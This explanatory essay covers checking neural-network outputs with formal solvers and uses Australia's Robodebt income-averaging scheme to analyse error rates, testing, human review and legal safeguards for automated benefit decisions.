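In one proposed system, a neural network suggests an answer and a formal checker tests it. If the answer fails, the network gets a specific message, such as "cell (3,4) conflicts with row 3", and tries again. After a fixed number of failures, an ordinary solver takes over. The user sees only answers that passed the checker or came from the solver, so none of them violate the formal rules, however unreliable the network is.

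The main evidence comes from Sudoku. SATNet, a network trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, solved 98.3% of puzzles in that range but only 3.2% of those with 17 to 34. A better network, AKOrN, reached 89.5% on the harder puzzles by generating 4,096 candidates for each and choosing among them. Checking a finished grid takes less than a millionth of a second. If a checker accepted AKOrN's correct grids and a solver solved the other 10.5% of puzzles, the combined system would solve every puzzle.

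SATNet and AKOrN are specialized networks, so their scores are weak evidence about language models. For language models, Kong and colleagues cite GPT-5, which solved 33% of a set of difficult Sudoku variants. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a current model may do much better. Kong and colleagues say a network would prove them wrong if it broke the rules in fewer than 1% of cases on unfamiliar puzzles, in a test announced in advance, with no checker and no rules built into its design.

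Such a network may well appear. Kong and colleagues respond with a theorem that every network gives wrong answers on some inputs, but the theorem doesn't show that those inputs are common enough to matter. Their stronger reply is that even if a model is right 99.9% of the time, its user can't tell whether a particular answer is one of the wrong ones.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's 722 October papers came with Lean code. It also reports that three of the roughly 400 others, under 1%, had since been retracted over a sign error. More errors may yet come to light. The low rate would not have helped anyone who had built on one of those three papers, and a proof checker catches this kind of mistake.

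Kong and colleagues say that language models with access to a solver sometimes skip the call, ignore the result or translate the problem wrongly. This is their answer to another objection, that a model can already call a solver when it needs one. Making the checker compulsory prevents the first two failures but not wrong translations, which were the main source of error with traffic law and refund policies.

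Many fields also have no complete formal rules. Kong and colleagues reply that a partial check is better than none. In drug discovery, for example, a program can enforce the rules of chemical bonding while a network estimates whether a molecule is toxic. A partial check is better in itself, but people may rely on it for things it doesn't cover. A caseworker who sees "checked" beside a decision may not ask whether the check included the exemption for carers. Kong and colleagues list compliance checking among the fields that meet their three conditions, but it meets the first only after people have agreed on what the regulations mean.

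Learned judges, such as the language models that checked answers in Amazon's test, are the most serious challenge to using a solver. Kong and colleagues object that even strong judges approve too many wrong answers to stay below their 1% limit. But a judge can read the rule in ordinary language, so it avoids errors in translating the rule into logic. In Amazon's test, where nobody had vetted the formal rules, the solver's share of wrong approvals was only slightly lower than the best single judge's.

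A solver has a clearer advantage once people have reviewed the formal rules. It applies them the same way every time, costs little to run, and can give an applicant or an auditor the exact rule behind a decision. Stronger models do not remove those advantages, but they could make fewer errors when translating into formal rules, which are errors no solver can find.

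## Robodebt and the error rate that rules about people can bear

A program applies its rules the same way to everyone, which helps people only if the rules are right. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find and reclaim overpaid social security benefits. The system used no language model. Its central rule, which people wrote and the program carried out, was wrong.

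In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Judge Murphy (2021) approved a settlement between the government and the people it had pursued. According to his judgment, the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis. That is about A$4,070 per person. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

### How averaging creates a false debt

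Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients report every two weeks. The tax office's figures come from employers and cover a longer period, usually up to a year. Robodebt compared the two and, if they differed, sent a letter asking the person to explain. If the person didn't reply or didn't adequately explain the difference, the program divided the tax office's figure by the number of fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

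Suppose a student, Mia, works full-time from July to December and earns $2,000 a fortnight. The Australian tax year starts in July, so she earns $26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year. From January to June she studies, earns nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under an invented income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200 a fortnight. Mia correctly reports no income and gets the full $500. The program then calculates:

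- Average income: $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Reduction in benefit: 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $400 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: 13 × $400 = $5,200

Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, which would bring Mia's debt to $5,720. She owes nothing.

The next table compares her with two other people who earn $26,000 in the same year and claim the benefit from January to June. Tom and Olga each earn $1,000 every fortnight, but Tom hides it and Olga reports it.

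| January to June, per fortnight | Mia | Tom | Olga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Reported income | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 | $100 |
| Total debt according to averaging | $5,200 | $5,200 | $0 |
| True total overpayment | $0 | $5,200 | $0 |

Averaging gives the right result for Tom and Olga because their income is steady. But the program has the same numbers for Mia as for Tom, an annual income of $26,000 and reports of zero income. No program could tell the two apart without data on when Mia earned the money.

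Employers often gave the tax office the dates of employment, and the program averaged income over that period. If Mia's employer had correctly entered July to December, she would have had no debt. But the dates could be wrong, and even correct dates don't help a casual worker whose hours change every week. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging suits students particularly badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't match.

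Deanna Amato's case shows how large the error could be. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the agency sent eight letters to an old address, received no reply, averaged her income and added the penalty. After she sued, it contacted her former employers. Victoria Legal Aid (2019), which represented her, reports that the debt shrank from $2,754 to $1.48. The program had treated a missing reply as evidence against her, much as a closed-world reasoner treats the absence of a painkiller from a patient's record as proof that the patient takes none.

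Some people did owe money, so fewer than 433,000 had a true debt of zero. The court's 2021 declaration also covers people like Tom. Under it, a debt decision was invalid if it relied only on averaged tax data, without other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant income. Averaging happens to give the right amount for Tom, but the agency has not shown that he owes it.

### Why the rule lasted four years

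People found the error easily and repeatedly. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet ministers in March 2015 didn't mention averaging. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later investigated Robodebt. Its report, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, describes a pilot whose results implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

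Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined each file and could ask employers for details. They reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each tax year. Robodebt started with 866,857 possible overpayments over three tax years, and its planned savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases. In January 2017 a worker at Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, told a journalist that the data matching was producing incorrect debts. According to a summary of the worker's complaints, the system also counted some income twice when it misidentified an employer, and staff were not allowed to check the results against evidence people had already supplied.

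By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. Murphy criticizes the government for neither following these decisions nor appealing them. Each decision helped the person who brought the case, but the program kept applying the same rule to everyone else.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. It cleared four other people. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke the law.

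Better testing would therefore not have been enough, because the pilot had already exposed the problem and the officials in charge carried on. An agency estimating the harm a faulty rule could do has to consider both how likely the fault is and how long the rule would stay in use after somebody noticed the fault.

The government recovered money by cutting people's current benefits, taking their tax refunds and sending debt collectors. Many people told the court of serious anxiety and shame at being treated as cheats, and a mother said her son had killed himself after receiving a demand. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Judge Beach (2026) refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. He approved a second settlement in June 2026, under which the government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the $112 million from 2021 and the refunds. The last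 individual claims should be paid by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Suppose an office decides 100,000 cases a month and each decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. It will average 1,000 wrong decisions a month, almost always between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose a single rule decides all the cases and has a 1% chance of being wrong for everyone. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000. An agency that looked only at the average would consider the two systems equally good.

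A faulty rule usually affects a particular group, such as people with irregular work. If it is wrong for 1,000 of the 100,000 households, the same 1,000 get the wrong amount every month. If the errors were scattered and changed from month to month, a given household would have practically no chance of getting twelve wrong decisions in a row. A family may be able to borrow enough to get through one month without food assistance, but probably not a whole year.

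Scattered errors are also easier to detect by sampling. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If a rule is wrong for one household in 1,000, a sample of that size has a 74% chance of including none of the affected households. And if the auditors compare the decisions with the program's own rule, they will find no errors in a sample of any size, because every decision follows the rule.

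Once someone recognizes a faulty rule, however, it is easier to repair than scattered errors, which have to be found one by one. A programmer can correct the rule once and search the records for everyone it affected. The Australian government eventually identified hundreds of thousands of averaged debts, though Murphy notes that this took a huge and expensive program of its own.

### Two hundred rules and three thousand tests

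A benefits program can easily have 200 rules. If each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. On average, two will be wrong. For a 95% chance that all 200 are right, each rule's chance of error would have to be about 1 in 3,900.

Testing can provide evidence of a low error rate, but it takes many cases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions are wrong, the agency needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing n tests in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. If one test fails, the agency needs about 4,700 in total. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 without a failure.

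An error rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still mean almost 100 wrong decisions a month in an office that decides 100,000 cases.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, but often they aren't. Rules share definitions, and a model that gets "household" wrong in one rule will probably get it wrong in others. Suppose the 200 rules form 20 groups of ten, and each group has a 1% chance that all its rules are wrong; otherwise all are right. The chance that every rule is right rises from 13% to 82%. The expected number of wrong rules is still two, but if any rule is wrong, at least ten are.

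Test cases can also resemble each other. Three thousand test households with steady wages would all pass under Robodebt's rule, because averaging is correct for steady wages. The 95% confidence applies only if the agency draws its tests at random from the cases it will decide. After a change in the law, or a recession that pushes more people into casual work, the old tests no longer represent those cases. Rerunning a case gives no new information if the program is deterministic, and with a language model, rerunning cannot expose a misreading that recurs every time.

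The same goes for reviewers. A second reviewer may well repeat the first one's mistake, because some statements mislead most readers, as "not (A and B)" did in the test by Warren and colleagues. Two reviewers who each overlook 10% of the errors may therefore together overlook more than the 1% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

An agency can check a rule with exact conditions without relying on random tests. If specialists have formalized the statute's fortnightly income test, an SMT solver can search for any pattern of earnings where averaging produces a debt and the statute does not. A counterexample needs only two fortnights, with someone earning $2,000 in the first, then earning nothing and claiming the benefit in the second. The solver would find this case even if nobody had thought of students. But, as with the dialysis requirements, it needs a correct formula for comparison.

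### The case against unreviewed steps

These calculations support the view that a person should review any step that could be wrong before it affects someone's benefits. The people affected are often those a mistake would harm most. Many people pursued under Robodebt could not easily repay the money, whether they owed it or not, and a household that loses food assistance may go without meals.

Repetition and the difficulty of noticing errors make this worse. If a program still applies Rosa's old income limit after the state has raised it, and refuses her, the refusal looks like any other. Unless she knows the new limit, she has no reason to complain. An office that measures its errors by counting complaints will underestimate them, especially for people who don't know the rules or have learned not to expect much from an appeal.

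A person can challenge a decision only if the office states the facts and the rule behind it. Mia could have answered a letter that said, "We have assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight from January to June." According to Murphy, the first letter told people that the tax office's information differed from theirs and that the government might use the tax office's information if they did not respond. Many then had trouble finding payslips from years earlier. They had a right of review, but they first had to prove what they had earned, using documents nobody had told them to keep.

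A language model's decision is also harder to appeal, because the stated reason may not have determined the result, and a second run might grant the benefit. The person appealing would have no fixed rule to dispute. If a program's rule is wrong, lawyers can read it and dispute it, as they did with Robodebt's income averaging.

### How often people get it wrong

The strongest reply to a requirement for perfection is that people also make many mistakes. The US Department of Agriculture put the national payment error rate in SNAP at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, well above the 6% threshold Congress set (USDA, 2026). The rate was 10.93% the year before (USDA, 2025). If an office could replace a process that was wrong 10% of the time with one that was wrong 1% of the time, requiring perfection would keep the worse process in place.

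Robodebt also supports this reply. People designed the scheme, argued for it and kept it going without a language model. A model given the income test in the statute might even have identified that the test requires fortnightly income figures.

FOX 4's *USDA* (2026) puts the SNAP errors at $10.1 billion, counting both overpayments and underpayments, so the 10.62% is a share of the money, not of households or caseworkers' decisions. It also largely misses people whom an office wrongly refused, because there was no payment to measure. It is therefore not comparable with the share of wrong answers in a test of language models.

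The error rate also does not measure people working alone. The charity Feeding America (2026) attributes the errors to unintentional mistakes by state agencies with outdated technology and too few staff. USDA stresses that the rate does not measure fraud. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, warns that the rate can fluctuate considerably and that the 2025 figure mostly reflects the period before that year's change in the law. To find out whether a model would do better, an agency would have to give the same applications to the model and to its caseworkers, then have specialists judge the results without knowing which ones came from the model.

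Even a fair comparison of error rates would leave out how the errors are distributed. Suppose caseworkers make scattered errors in 5% of 100,000 monthly decisions, one per household, while a program with one faulty rule is wrong about the same 1,000 households each month. Over a year, the caseworkers make 60,000 wrong decisions and the program makes 12,000. But the program's errors leave 1,000 households with the wrong amount all year, while the caseworkers' errors average just over half a month per household. In practice, the difference will usually be smaller, because a caseworker's error can also last until the next renewal and an office can train all its staff to make the same mistake.

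Caseworkers make mistakes too, so it is unreasonable to demand that a program be perfect, but its decisions still need review. The most damaging errors are those that nobody has the time or authority to correct. Robodebt saved money by removing the officers who used to examine each file and could have corrected such errors.

States will soon have a stronger financial reason to automate. Grocery Dive reports that from fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027, states with error rates above 6% will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits. A system that refuses doubtful applicants would reduce overpayments and could lower a state's error rate while leaving more eligible people without food benefits. A state that buys such a system should therefore measure wrongful refusals separately.

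### Drafting rules and deciding cases

If people must properly review every step a model performs, an agency can still use the model to draft rules, but would save little by using it to decide cases. If specialists need two hours to check each of 200 draft rules, the review takes 400 hours, or ten weeks' work for one person. If the agency makes 100,000 decisions a month and each takes ten minutes to check, reviewing one month's decisions takes almost 17,000 hours, or about nine years' work for one person.

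A draft rule also stays the same while people examine it, so they can run it on difficult cases, publish it and let outsiders look for faults. The Digital Government Hub's summary of the Georgetown experiments calls for such human review and ranks accuracy and equity above efficiency. If the model gets ten of the 200 drafts wrong, that mostly means more work for the reviewers. The errors affect applicants only if they remain after the review.

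A model that decides each case afresh still poses this danger. If it has learned an immigration rule that Congress has since changed, it will apply the old rule to one applicant after another. Some of its errors will then be scattered and others repeated, and an engineer can't correct the repeated ones by changing a line of code. A share of wrong approvals like the 5.6% in Amazon's test may be acceptable for answers that a caseworker reads first, but not for letters that go straight to applicants.

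Some offices might let a program approve benefits automatically but have a person review every refusal. This protects applicants from the worst immediate error, a wrongful refusal. But a wrong approval can become a debt if the office discovers the overpayment and asks for the money back after the family has spent it. Automatic approval is safer if the office promises not to reclaim money from people who answered its questions truthfully.

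The acceptable error rate depends on the use. A model that gets one draft in twenty wrong can still be useful if specialists reliably find the mistakes. When a decision takes money away from someone, even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is too high if that person can't see the reason, has to prove the agency wrong and loses the money in the meantime. The same rate may be acceptable if payments continue during an appeal and someone who can change the decision reviews the case within days.

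### Legal duties and appeals

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A national law can authorize such decisions if it protects people's rights. The restriction does not depend on the technology, so it can cover a simple averaging program as well as a language model.

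The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements, but they do not yet apply to benefits. Its Annex III, as adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The duties for these systems include human oversight, and people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the regulation to July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems.

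Robodebt would probably fall outside the AI Act. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and income averaging was such a rule. It is less clear whether the Act covers ordinary code that applies a rule drafted by a language model. An agency that wants to protect its applicants should not make its safeguards depend on whether the Act applies, because a wrong rule does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it.

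In the United States, the most important protections predate the technology. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments. Federal SNAP rules also give households a right to a fair hearing. These duties apply whether a caseworker or software made the decision, so an agency that can't explain the software's result will have difficulty defending it.

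A hearing can correct one person's benefits without changing the rule, as the 29 tribunal decisions in Australia did. Some of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this problem. The commission proposed that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and that a public body audit such systems. It also asked the agency to identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions and report them to senior officials. After a first ruling in favor of someone like Mia, those officials could suspend the rule and search for everyone else whose debt came from averaging.
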